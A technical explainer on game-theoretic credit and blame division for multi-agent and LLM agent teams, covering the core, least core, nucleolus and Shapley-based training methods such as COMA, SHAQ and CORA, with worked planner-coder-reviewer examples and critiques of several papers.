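For identical agents, the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the time-sharing test applied earlier to the three pairs, reduces to a comparison of scores per member. The core is non-empty exactly when no smaller team has a higher score per member than the full team. Swapping identical agents turns one core division into another, and the average of core divisions is also in the core, so if the core contains any division, it contains the equal split. The equal split is in the core exactly when no smaller team scores more per member than the full team.

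Few teams meet this condition if their members can do the work alone. In the earlier example of agents that duplicate work, one agent solves 20 tasks and two solve 35, or 17.5 each, so the core is empty as soon as the second agent joins. In another earlier example, three models with a perfect judge score 93.6% together, or 31.2 points per model. Adding the extra models is worthwhile, but each model could claim the 60 points it would score alone.

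Convex games always have a non-empty core, but Yan and Procaccia observe that machine learning is usually the opposite of convex, because each extra feature or piece of data helps less than the last. Likewise, when a team's skills overlap, each new member adds less than the last.

Specialised roles can make the core non-empty. If no coalition can score without one particular agent, and extra agents never lower the score, giving that agent all the credit leaves every coalition with at least what it could score alone. When a score is either success or failure, the core is non-empty only if some agent is indispensable, as Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026) note in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*. For a single programming task, an indispensable agent is one that is in every line-up that solves it. A developer can learn from the core of such a game which agents are indispensable, but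 little about the others.

*A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025) notes that determining whether the core is non-empty is NP-hard for most kinds of game. This is no obstacle for small teams. With seven agents, the linear program has one condition for each of 127 coalitions. An ordinary laptop solves it almost instantly, so most of the computation goes into running the coalitions.

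### Approximating the least core

Yan and Procaccia reduce that expense by sampling some of the coalitions and solving the linear program for those alone. They built on *Statistical Cost Sharing* by Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), which did this for games with a non-empty core. Yan and Procaccia prove that, for n players, a sample of roughly

(n + log(1/Δ)) / δ²

coalitions is enough, up to a constant factor. With probability at least 1 − Δ, the resulting division leaves at most a share δ of all coalitions with a shortfall larger than the least core's own.

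Ignoring its constant factor, the formula gives 1,300 coalitions for ten agents with δ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.05, which is more than the 1,023 possible. For 20 agents it gives 2,300 out of more than a million. The guarantee is therefore useful only for teams much larger than most developers run. Yan and Procaccia's second bound grows only with the logarithm of n, but it depends on the ratio of the highest coalition score to the lowest, so it fails when a coalition, such as a reviewer working alone, scores 0.

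Even when δ is small, an agent's credit can be far off. Suppose a sample from the three-agent example contains every coalition except that of the coder and reviewer. The program then finds a division with no shortfall, and the egalitarian tie-break gives 40 to the planner, 10 to the coder and 0 to the reviewer. This division satisfies the least core's limit for six of the seven coalitions, but the planner's credit is 40 instead of 23.3.

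Harris and colleagues look for the missing coalitions deliberately, using a method called constraint generation. It starts with a few coalitions, solves the program, searches for a coalition that the solution leaves short, adds it and solves again. In the three-agent example it could run as follows:

| Coalitions in the program | Credits (planner, coder, reviewer) | Largest shortfall among the other pairs |
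|---|---|---|
| Planner and coder | 25, 25, 0 | Planner and reviewer, 15 |
| Also planner and reviewer | 40, 10, 0 | Coder and reviewer, 25 |
| Also coder and reviewer | 23.3, 18.3, 8.3 | None left to add |

Harris and colleagues tested the method by dividing credit among web documents that a language model uses to answer a question. A group of documents scored 1 if Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly from those documents alone, and 0 otherwise. With 32 documents per question from BrowseComp-Plus, random sampling used 8,192 model calls. Constraint generation with a random search for short coalitions reached about the same result with a median of roughly 2,200 calls. Using a language model to guess which coalitions were short reduced the median to 64–145 calls, but the shortfalls were often somewhat larger. These versions also missed up to 47% of the documents that could answer the question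 alone.

Both sampling and the random search left the worst-off 1% of coalitions short by at least 0.64 out of a total credit of 1, so these divisions were far from stable.

Other methods avoid solving large linear programs. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts from an equal split and checks one coalition at a time. If a coalition is short by more than the allowed ε, the method raises its members' credits equally to close the gap, then adjusts everyone's credit to restore the total. For example, with 16.7 each and ε = 8.3, the planner and coder together need 41.7 but have 33.3, so each gains 4.2. Everyone then loses 2.8, which leaves the planner and coder with 18.1 each and the third agent with 13.9. Repeating this for every coalition converges to a division within the allowed shortfall, and a more elaborate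 version also finds the smallest ε. *Neural Payoff Machines* (Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues, 2022) trains neural networks to propose fair and stable divisions directly.

The nucleolus is much harder to approximate. Yan and Procaccia prove that any algorithm with a comparable guarantee may need a number of coalition scores that grows in proportion to 2^(n/3). *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) proposes a smoothed rule, the entropic least core, that considers all coalitions but gives most weight to those with large shortfalls. It approaches the nucleolus as the smoothing decreases.

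### How mistakes in the scores affect the least core

Harris and colleagues also show that a few wrong scores can change the least core completely. Divide the players into two halves, A and B. In truth a coalition succeeds only if it contains all of A, but the developer's estimate also counts it as successful if it contains all of B. (The paper's formula has "and" instead of "or" here, but its results hold only with "or".)

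With ten players, the estimate is wrong about 31 of the 1,023 coalitions, or 3%. With 32 players, it is wrong about fewer than 2 in 100,000. In the true game, the core gives everything to A, so the shortfall is 0. In the estimated game, A and B can each earn the whole reward separately, so the best division gives them half each and the shortfall is 1/2.

Their general bound shows why the share of wrong scores is a poor guide to the error in the least core's shortfall. That error is at most the largest average error produced by any schedule that runs coalitions for different fractions of the time and keeps every player active equally often. One such schedule runs A half the time and B the other half, and it spends half its time on a coalition that the estimate gets wrong.

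In this example, the Shapley value makes the same error as the least core. By symmetry, it gives B half the credit in the estimated game, though B's true share is 0. A single lucky run by B would be enough to move half the reward, so a developer using either rule should check any surprising success by a small group before trusting the credits.

### The case for replacing the Shapley value

Yan and Procaccia argue that the least core is often a better rule than the Shapley value, not just one that takes less computation. The egalitarian least core satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, and lacks only additivity. They consider this a small loss, because a developer can define the score over the whole test set from the beginning. If the mixture of tasks changes, however, the developer has to solve the optimization problem again, whereas Shapley values for each kind of task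 only need reweighting. Solving it again takes little work if the developer has kept the scores for each kind of task.

They also point to behavioural studies in which the core predicted how people divide payments in markets, and say that the Shapley value has weaker empirical support. That evidence is a good reason to consider the core when paying people, but it doesn't show which software agent to improve.

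Their own experiments divided credit among features and among training data points. On three datasets with 10 to 14 features, divisions computed from a small sample of coalitions satisfied the least core's conditions for nearly all coalitions. They then ranked data points by credit and removed the best or worst ones, expecting that with a good ranking this would change a model's accuracy quickly. With up to 50,000 coalition scores, the least core did better than two methods of estimating the Shapley value, clearly on synthetic data and slightly on photographs of dogs and fish.

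In *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023) repeated the work and reproduced the approximation result almost exactly. The least core again did best at finding the most valuable data, but its advantage on the photographs was only about 0.5% in accuracy, which they considered inconclusive. It was no better than the Shapley value at finding the least valuable data, and in a test with deliberately mislabelled emails, the Shapley method detected about 50% more of the errors.

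They also failed to confirm that the least core gives clean data a larger share as the rest of the data becomes noisier, because the share stayed roughly constant. On the synthetic data, the leave-one-out difference performed about as well as the game-theoretic methods with a tiny fraction of the computation, which suggests that this test was too easy to distinguish the rules. They concluded that the least core shares the Shapley value's main weaknesses, heavy computation and sensitivity to randomness, and pointed to the Banzhaf value as more robust to noise.

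### Does stability matter if agents cannot leave?

The economic argument for the core depends on a group being able to take its work elsewhere. Data sellers can do this, and so can the website owners whose documents Harris and colleagues credit. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado question whether the core's stability condition matters in machine learning generally. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) interprets stability for learning agents to mean that no subset prefers to train on its own, but agents that share one reward and one owner have no such preference.

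Nagarajan and colleagues offer a reason that does not depend on leaving. They consider a player that lowers the score of the complete set, which they call a contextual distractor. If it helps smaller groups, an averaging rule can still give it a high credit. The least core limits that credit. Everyone except agent i must receive at least the score they achieve without i, minus ε, so

agent i's credit ≤ agent i's leave-one-out difference + ε.

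In the three-agent example, every agent reaches this limit. The least-core credits are the leave-one-out differences of 15, 10 and 0 plus 8.3 each, which is an equal share of the 25 tasks that leave-one-out does not distribute.

To test the idea on classifiers, Nagarajan and colleagues added a red marker to every dog picture in a training set and to some of the cat pictures. The marker became a sign of "dog" and could lower the model's "cat" score for a picture of a cat. In this experiment and on natural images, the Shapley value and other methods often gave such distractors more credit than the least core did.

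Suppose the reviewer in the team of three starts to distract the other two, so that the full team solves 45 tasks while the planner and coder alone still solve 50.

| Rule | Planner | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 18.3 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| Least core | 21.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Leave-one-out difference | 10 | 5 | −5 |

The least core reduces the reviewer's credit but keeps it positive, because the shortfall has grown to 11.7. Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem does not cover this reviewer, because it assumes that a player's average contribution never rises as the group grows. The reviewer adds 0 by itself but an average of 37.5 when it joins one teammate.

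The case for stability is therefore weak when a single developer controls the agents. The leave-one-out difference shows the harm directly and needs only the scores of the full team and the three pairs. Those scores also show, without any division of credit, that the planner and coder would do better as a pair. Stability applies literally when agents can choose their partners, as in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026). Some researchers also use the core or the nucleolus as a training signal, as in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025). The case for that use depends on whether it improves training.

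### Dividing a loss instead of a gain

Sometimes a developer wants to divide a cost, such as the blame for a failure. The core's condition then reverses, and no group should be assigned more of the cost than it would cause alone. Balkanski and colleagues give the example of phone apps that share a GPS reading. Under a core division, no app is blamed for more battery use than it would cause running by itself.

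*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) applies cooperative game theory to dividing blame among agents. The loss to be divided is the reward of the best possible joint behaviour minus the reward the team earned. A coalition's score is the most its members could improve the reward by changing their own behaviour while the other agents' behaviour stays the same. An agent's credit depends on how the team would do without it, while its blame depends on how the team would do if it behaved as well as possible, so the same planner can deserve both the most credit and the most blame.

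They compare the Shapley and Banzhaf values with three other rules. The first assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could achieve by changing only its own behavior. The second, which resembles the core, assigns as much total blame as it can without giving any group more than the loss that group could have prevented. The third, average participation, is a rule they introduce. It divides each group's preventable loss equally among the members who can affect the outcome, then averages over all groups.

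| Property | Requirement | Rules that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Total blame does not exceed the loss | Shapley, core-like, average participation |
| Efficiency | Total blame equals the loss | Shapley |
| Rationality | No group gets more blame than the loss it could have prevented | Core-like |
| Symmetry | Equal contributions to the loss bring equal blame | All except core-like |
| Invariance | An agent whose correction never helps gets no blame | All five |
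| Contribution monotonicity | Blame depends only on marginal contributions and never falls when they rise | Shapley, Banzhaf, changing alone |
| Performance monotonicity | Blame does not rise when an agent switches to behaviour that is as good or better for the team | Changing alone |

Average participation satisfies weaker versions of efficiency and performance monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. A two-agent example shows why. A planner has written a poor plan, and the team solves no tasks whether or not the coder follows it. With a good plan, the team would solve 100 tasks if the coder followed it and none otherwise.

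- If the coder followed the poor plan, only the planner needs to change. Invariance gives the coder no blame, and efficiency gives the planner all 100.
- If the coder ignored the plan, both must change before anything improves. Symmetry and efficiency give each of them 50.
- The team's score was 0 in both cases, so performance monotonicity requires the coder's blame to be the same in both. It cannot be both 0 and 50.

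The Shapley value gives the coder 0 blame for following the poor plan and 50 for ignoring it. This is useful for debugging, because ignoring plans is a real fault that the poor plan happened to hide. But it is a bad incentive. If ignoring the plan solved one task, the coder's blame would still be 49.5, compared with 0.5 for following the plan and solving nothing.

One of their experiments shows how the rules differ when agents need to coordinate. Four agents choose between two levels of a graph at each step, and the team succeeds if at least m of them choose the lower one. All four always choose the upper level. With the loss scaled to 100, the definitions give these totals of blame:

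| Rule | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Banzhaf value | 50 | 150 | 150 | 50 |
| Changing alone | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Core-like rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 100 | 73 | 33 | 7 |

If a failure can be fixed only by changing two or more agents together, a rule that blames each agent for what it could fix alone assigns no blame to any of them. A developer who tests one correction at a time will therefore miss the failure.

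Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider incomplete knowledge of how the agents behave. They want a rule that never assigns an agent more blame than it would with full knowledge. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Calculating blame from an estimate of the agents' behaviour typically assigned an agent too much, and the excess grew with uncertainty. Assigning each agent the lowest plausible blame avoided this but left more of the loss unexplained.

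These experiments used worlds small enough to compute the best possible behaviour. Nobody can compute it for a language-model coder, so a developer would have to use a substitute, such as a human correction or a stronger model's output. The blame would then depend on how good that substitute was.

Later work moved from average performance to particular events. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) looks for the decisions that caused a specific outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides the probability of a bad outcome. In its example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. Had they braked, the first would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability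 0.6.

A coalition's score here is the probability of a crash if its members behave as they did and the others do their best to prevent it. The score is 1 for both vehicles together, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone, and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the empty coalition. The first vehicle's Shapley value is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is 0.24. The first is more responsible because its brakes were more likely to work. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither vehicle because it is the probability that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

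## Training agents on individual credit

A developer can also train each agent on its credited share of the team's reward. Most work on this method comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, though developers have begun to apply it to language-model teams.

Each agent has a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that assigns a probability to each available action. A critic is another network that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or an action, and it is needed only during training. The advantage of an action is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward before the choice. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. The simplest way to train a team is to give every agent the advantage of the team's joint action.

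### Why a shared reward teaches slowly

Suppose each of n agents works or idles with equal probability in every round, and the shared reward is the number of agents that work. Working always adds 1 to the reward, but an agent can learn this only by comparing its rewards from rounds when it worked and rounds when it idled. The other agents' choices add noise with a variance of (n − 1)/4 to each round's reward, so the agent needs about 4(n − 1) rounds before the difference of 1 is twice its standard error. That is 8 rounds in a team of three, 36 in a team of ten and 396 in a team of a hundred.

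The noise can also undo good learning. If a team has found the best joint action and one agent tries something worse, the shared advantage turns negative, and every other agent becomes less likely to repeat its correct action.

### Difference rewards and COMA

The oldest remedy is the leave-one-out difference. David Wolpert and colleagues trained agents on difference rewards, which *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) describes as the team's reward minus the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action. If the default is idling, each agent in the example above gets exactly 1 when it works and 0 when it idles, whatever the others do. An agent therefore needs only one round of working and one of idling to learn from, however large the team is.

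Computing the second reward requires either a simulator that can replay the step or a good model of the task. Jakob Foerster and colleagues replaced the replay with a critic in 2018, in a method called COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). The critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected future reward when the team takes joint action a in state s. COMA also replaces the fixed default with an average over what the agent might have done:

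creditᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(s, a with a′ in place of agent i's action), summed over agent i's possible actions a′.

Suppose an agent chooses one action 75% of the time and another 25% of the time. Given what the teammates did, the critic predicts 40 for the first action and 60 for the second. The weighted average is 45, so the first action's credit is −5 and the second's is +15.

Both methods change one agent's action and hold the others fixed. In the earlier team with two interchangeable coders, each coder would therefore get a credit of 0 when both work well, and neither would have a reason to keep working well.

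### Shapley values from a critic

Jianhong Wang and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with SQDDPG, which trains agents on Shapley values. They treat each state of the environment as a separate cooperative game, in which a coalition's score is the future reward that its members can earn from that state onwards. This extends the Shapley value from a single division to a task with many steps. The method works as follows:

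1. Draw a random joining order and let C be the agents that come before agent i.
2. Give a neural network the state and the actions of C and i. The network outputs an estimate of i's marginal contribution to C.
3. Repeat this for several orders and average the estimates to get agent i's Shapley value.
4. Adjust the network so that the agents' Shapley values add up to the reward that the team earns.
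5. Change each agent's policy in the direction that raises its own Shapley value.

Training compares only the total in step 4 with a real reward, so the data constrain the sum of the credits much more tightly than how that sum is split among the agents. Li and colleagues also object that the network relies on agents acting one after another, whereas in most of these tasks they act at the same time.

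Wang and colleagues followed SQDDPG with SHAQ in 2022. SHAQ uses Q-learning, in which each agent learns a value for every action and usually takes the action with the highest value. The researchers proved that a Shapley value exists for tasks with many steps and one shared reward by showing how to construct it. They also extended the core to such tasks, requiring that in every state, when all agents take their best actions, the values of each coalition's members add up to at least the future reward that the coalition could secure.

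SQDDPG and SHAQ assume that the game is convex, which guarantees that the Shapley value is in the core. But *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* points out that the games in these tasks need not be convex and may have an empty core. For example, convexity fails in a combat game if three units are enough to destroy an enemy, because a fourth attacker adds nothing. The algorithms still run on such games and lose only the guarantee of stability, which matters little when agents cannot leave the team.

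#### Replacing actions with defaults

Li and colleagues propose Shapley Counterfactual Credits, a method that trains one central critic on all the agents' observations and actions. It doesn't need the sequential assumption or a special network for marginal contributions. To score a coalition, it replaces the members' actions with a default action and measures how far the critic's estimate falls. It samples coalitions at every time step and averages the marginal contributions.

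This method scores a coalition by how much the team loses without it, rather than by what the coalition could achieve alone. Both ways of scoring give the same Shapley values, because reversing every joining order turns one calculation into the other. In the three-agent example, removing only the planner lowers the team's score by 15, but the planner's Shapley value is still 20.

The method depends on the critic being accurate for joint actions in which many agents take the default action, and the team may rarely have tried such joint actions in training. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on combat tasks from the video game StarCraft II, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks.

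#### Mixing shared and individual credit

Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, try to make training on Shapley values more stable. Their method, HIS, splits half of the team's value equally and the other half by Shapley value. They compare this to a base salary with a performance bonus. The planner, coder and reviewer would get 18.3, 17.1 and 14.6 instead of their Shapley values of 20, 17.5 and 12.5.

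HIS trains agents on the sum of two signals. One is the ordinary signal from the shared reward, and the other uses Shapley values for actions stored from earlier runs, so the agents can still learn from old data. HIS samples several coalitions for each agent, as SQDDPG does, and a central critic scores them. Unlike SQDDPG, HIS trains this critic directly on the team's reward and does not require the agents' credits to add up to the critic's estimate.

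Ding and colleagues state a theorem that, in a convex game, their mixed division, HIS, always lies in the core. A two-agent game is a counterexample. Suppose agent 1 scores 10 alone, agent 2 scores 0 alone, and together they score 10. This game is convex, and the only division in its core gives agent 1 all 10, but HIS gives agent 1 only 7.5. The proof fails because it splits half of each coalition's own score equally among that coalition's members, whereas HIS splits half of the full team's score equally among all agents, which can give each member less. The error does not affect the experiments, because the agents cannot leave the team.

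Those experiments cover 21 tasks with continuous actions, including pairs of robot hands and simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents. With five random seeds per method, HIS did better on all 21 tasks than HAPPO, HATRPO, MAPPO and HASAC, four strong methods that train on a shared reward.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the Shapley value to the successive actions of a single agent, with time steps as the players instead of teammates.

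### Core Credit Assignment

Core Credit Assignment (CORA), introduced in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, replaces the Shapley value with a version of the least core and does not assume convexity. Its coalition scores are advantages. The coalitional advantage of C asks how much better than usual the team would do if the members of C took the actions they have just tried and everyone else acted according to their current policies:

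A_C = [average of Q(s, a_C, others' actions), with the others' actions drawn from their current policies] − V(s).

V(s) is the expected reward from state s before anyone acts. For the whole team, A_C is the ordinary shared advantage.

#### A good action and a bad one

The paper illustrates the idea with two agents. Agent 1 tries an action worth +5 when agent 2 behaves as usual, and agent 2 tries an action worth −5 when agent 1 behaves as usual. Together the two actions are worth −5. A shared advantage gives both agents −5, which discourages agent 1's good action.

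CORA looks for credits A₁ and A₂ that add up to −5 and leave each agent at most ε below its own coalitional advantage:

- A₁ ≥ 5 − ε
- A₂ ≥ −5 − ε

Adding the two conditions gives −5 ≥ 0 − 2ε, so ε must be at least 2.5. At that value, the only solution is (2.5, −7.5). Agent 1's action becomes more likely, and agent 2 gets all of the blame.

The Shapley value gives the same answer here. Agent 1 adds 5 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, an average of 2.5. Agent 2 adds −5 if it joins first and −10 if it joins second, an average of −7.5. With two agents, the two rules agree whenever the separate advantages add up to more than the joint advantage.

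The rules can differ with three agents. In the paper's other example, the agents' separate advantages are −1, −2 and −2. Agents 1 and 2 together are worth 1, agents 1 and 3 are worth 0, agents 2 and 3 are worth 5, and all three are worth −2. Agents 2 and 3 have therefore found a good combination of actions, which agent 1's action spoils.

| Credit rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
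| Shared advantage | −2 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| COMA | −7 | −2 | −3 | −12 |
| Shapley value | −1.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −2 |
| Least core | −3.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 | −2 |

Only the least core encourages both agent 2 and agent 3. The paper gives (−4, 1, 1) as a possible solution, with a largest shortfall of 4, but the credits in the table's last row reduce it to the minimum of 3.3.

#### What changes on average

Most of these single-sample differences disappear when averaged over many samples. When agent 1 repeats its good action while agent 2 behaves as usual, the shared advantage averages +5 by definition, and COMA's credit and the Shapley value also average +5. In general, if the agents choose their actions independently, each of agent i's marginal contributions, averaged over the others' actions, equals the advantage of i's action on its own.

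So when the critic is exact, the data is fresh and the update is a single small step, a shared advantage, COMA and the Shapley value all push an agent in the same direction on average, but they add different amounts of noise. This fits the earlier example of agents that work or idle, where the agents learned slowly from the shared reward but were not misled by it.

The least core can change the direction as well, because it is not a weighted average of marginal contributions. Suppose two agents' separate advantages are 3 and 1 and their joint advantage is 6. The Shapley value gives them 4 and 2. The core contains many divisions here, and CORA chooses the most even one, 3 and 3. Experiments are needed to show whether this change of direction helps. The argument holds only approximately in practice, since critics make errors and CORA updates the policies ten times on each batch of data.

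#### How CORA computes the credits

At each time step, CORA samples coalitions, usually about half of them, and estimates their advantages. It draws 16 or 64 sets of actions for the absent agents and averages the critic's estimates. A critic may overestimate the value of combinations it has rarely been trained on, so CORA trains two critics and uses the lower estimate.

CORA then finds the credits that minimize the sum of ε and a small penalty on their variance. Without the penalty, the solution might give all the credit to one agent and leave the others with nothing to learn from. CORA does not let ε fall below 0, so when the core is non-empty, the penalty alone determines the division.

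One variant speeds up the estimates by simplifying the critic to a sum of a term for the state, a term for each agent's action and a term for each pair of actions. This is a cooperative game abstraction of order 2, learned for every state. To average over an absent agent's actions, the variant replaces that agent's action with its action probabilities, so it needs no random draws. However, the critic cannot represent effects that depend on three or more agents at once.

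The paper also proves lower bounds on how much more likely a coalition's actions become after an update. For one kind of policy update, if each agent's network can represent its credits exactly, the bound is proportional to A_C − ε, minus a term that vanishes for small steps. In the two-agent example, A_C − ε is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so agent 1's good action is certain to become more likely if the step is small enough. A more general bound replaces ε with (1 + |C|) × ε, which gives 5 − 2 × 2.5 = 0 and so doesn't guarantee an increase.

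#### Results

The main baselines were MAPPO, which gives every agent the shared advantage, and HAPPO, which does the same but updates the agents one after another. The tests used 5 or 8 random seeds per method. CORA won more often than either baseline on all five StarCraft maps and had higher returns on three football tasks. On simulated robots it did best on four of five tasks, while HAPPO did slightly better on a two-agent version of HalfCheetah, a running robot.

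CORA also did better on matrix games, where the team's reward depends only on the combination of actions it chooses. In the hardest version, 5 to 15 combinations give high rewards and all the others give between −10 and 0, so if one agent alone switches away from a mediocre combination, the reward usually falls. These games are a more direct test of the problem CORA is meant to solve than the robot tasks are.

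In a five-agent game, which has 30 coalitions besides the empty one and the full team, sampling more coalitions generally helped, especially early in training. Samples of 10 or 15 coalitions were still competitive.

### Nucleolus credit

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that a large team often does better by splitting into small groups that each handle a subtask. They also argue that methods which treat the whole team as one coalition do not encourage such splitting.

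The method gives each agent its own network, which estimates the value of that agent's actions. A separate network estimates what any coalition could achieve, given the state and its members' actions, with placeholders for absent agents. A coalition's shortfall is the amount by which its members' values fall below the coalition's estimated value. During training, the method multiplies the largest shortfall by an adjustable weight and adds it to the target for the agents' values, which raises those values until the shortfall shrinks.

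This training penalises only the largest shortfall, so in effect it aims for the least core, whereas a true nucleolus would reduce the smaller shortfalls too. The proof that the values converge also requires the weights that turn the team's value into individual ones to add up to no more than 1/(γ + λ), where γ is the discount on future rewards and λ is the weight on the shortfall.

Li and colleagues compared their method with four others on six StarCraft maps. VDN learns individual values that add up to the team's value, and QMIX lets the team's value be any function that never falls when an individual value rises. OW-QMIX is a weighted version of QMIX, and SHAQ is the Shapley method described above. These are approximate final win rates:

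| Map | Nucleolus | SHAQ | VDN | QMIX | OW-QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (easy) | near 100% | 45% | 85% | 80% | near 100% |
| 2c vs 64zg | near 100% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3s vs 5z | near 100% | at most 60% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 5m vs 6m | near 100% | 70% | at most 40% | near 100% | at most 40% |
| 8m vs 9m | 80% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Corridor (very hard) | above 90% | at most 20% | 80% | at most 20% | at most 20% |

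The nucleolus method had the clearest lead on 8m vs 9m, where eight marines fight nine. On 3s vs 5z and 5m vs 6m, it learned faster than QMIX, but QMIX eventually reached about the same win rate. In a separate task where eight predators hunt four prey, QMIX had the best final performance, catching the prey in about 25 turns. The nucleolus method learned quickly, but its results varied more.

SHAQ did worse than VDN on four of the six maps, although VDN does not compute marginal contributions. A principled rule for dividing credit evidently does not guarantee better training. Li and colleagues report median win rates but do not give the number of training runs in the main text, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

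They also show replays in which units split into groups, with some drawing enemy fire while others attack. The groups look sensible, but the replays come only from their own method, and units trained with QMIX or VDN may split up in the same way.

### Teams whose members change

All of these methods assume a fixed team that the developer trains together. In n-agent ad hoc teamwork, the developer controls only some of the agents, and the team changes from one episode to the next. A controller for part of an electricity grid, for example, has to work with controllers that other companies built. Coalition values are especially hard to estimate here because the coalitions include unfamiliar agents.

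Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Machine*, avoid estimating coalition values altogether. Since the axioms single out the Shapley value, they try to build the axioms into training and let the agents' values settle accordingly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, develop the approach further. They implement three axioms:

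- Efficiency: each agent trains on the team's reward minus the part that the critics currently credit to the others. If the team earns 10 and the critics credit 6 to the others at that step, the agent gets 4. An extra penalty pushes the agents' values to add up to the team's value.
- Symmetry: the agents share one network, so changing their labels changes only the labels on their values.
- Linearity, a stronger form of additivity: the critic learns from a weighted average of returns over different numbers of steps, a standard technique called truncated TD(λ). The number of returns in the average equals the number of non-empty coalitions, which is 7 for three agents and 31 for five.

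The claim that this produces Shapley values is weaker than it looks. Shapley's theorem is about a rule for dividing the score of every possible game. Within a single game, efficiency and symmetry allow many divisions. In the three-agent example, no two agents are interchangeable, so any division that adds up to 50 satisfies both. Linearity determines the division only by treating the game as a sum of simpler games with known divisions, each multiplied by its interaction weight. The algorithm never estimates those weights and uses a fixed, steadily shrinking sequence instead.

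Wang and colleagues also assume a link between coalitions and returns. They pair the smallest coalition with the one-step return, the next smallest with the two-step return, and so on, because estimates for larger coalitions and longer returns both tend to be noisier. This makes the pairing plausible, but the axiom does not imply it.

Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that interaction weights are positive, on the grounds that this holds in every superadditive game. The game with the planner, coder and reviewer is a counterexample, because it is superadditive but the weight for all three together is −75. The paper's illustration covers only a pair of agents, for which the claim is true. Games in which every interaction weight is positive are always convex, so the framework assumes more than superadditivity.

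#### Results with unfamiliar teammates

Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the Shapley Machine with POAM, a method in which each agent learns to predict its teammates' behaviour from its own observations. With five seeds per method, the Shapley Machine did better on a predator–prey task and two smaller StarCraft tasks. It only matched POAM on the two largest StarCraft tasks, 8v9 and 10v11, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not work well at large scale. Their formula gives 1,023 coalitions for a team of ten, but an episode has only 150 steps, so they had to use the episode length instead.

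In 2026, Wang and colleagues added a second base method, IPPO, in which every agent trains on its own observations. They also separated the effects of the axioms by testing the Banzhaf Machine, which leaves out efficiency and trains every agent on the full shared reward. The name is loose, because many rules besides the Banzhaf value satisfy symmetry and linearity. The comparison is still useful because the Banzhaf Machine differs from its base method only in the number of returns the critic averages.

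The Banzhaf Machine's results on the smaller tasks suggest that part of the gain came from this change to the critic and not from dividing credit. Adding efficiency usually helped, though sometimes only slightly. The Shapley version of POAM also did best with teammates from familiar algorithms but separate training runs, except on 10v11. With unfamiliar types of teammate, the version without efficiency was usually as good or better, though the confidence intervals in these last tests are wide.

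The number of coalitions does not seem to be a precise guide to how many returns to use. On 5v6, the 2025 study found that 20 returns did as well as 31. The 2026 study found almost no difference between 31 and 70 returns, because the weights shrink and the later returns barely matter.

### Division rules or better critics?

Methods that divide credit usually change other parts of training too. CORA differs from MAPPO in its division rule, but it also adds two critics, uses the lower of their estimates and averages over other agents' actions. Any of these changes could improve learning. Its ablations, experiments that remove or change one part at a time, vary only the number of sampled coalitions and the penalty on uneven credits. None keeps the critics and replaces the core with the Shapley value or the shared advantage. Several of its tasks also have only two agents, where the core and the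 Shapley value often coincide.

The ablations of HIS are more informative. Ding and colleagues replaced the Shapley values with the shared value and kept the rest of the method, which made performance much worse on the three tasks they tried. Using Shapley values without the shared signal also did worse than combining the two. These results are good evidence that individual credit helped on those tasks, but a leave-one-out difference from the same critic might have worked as well as the Shapley value.

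The nucleolus results cannot settle the matter either, because the method has a coalition network that VDN and QMIX lack and differs from SHAQ in more than the division rule. Comparing the Shapley Machine with the Banzhaf Machine isolates the effect of the efficiency axiom, but neither computes a coalition's value.

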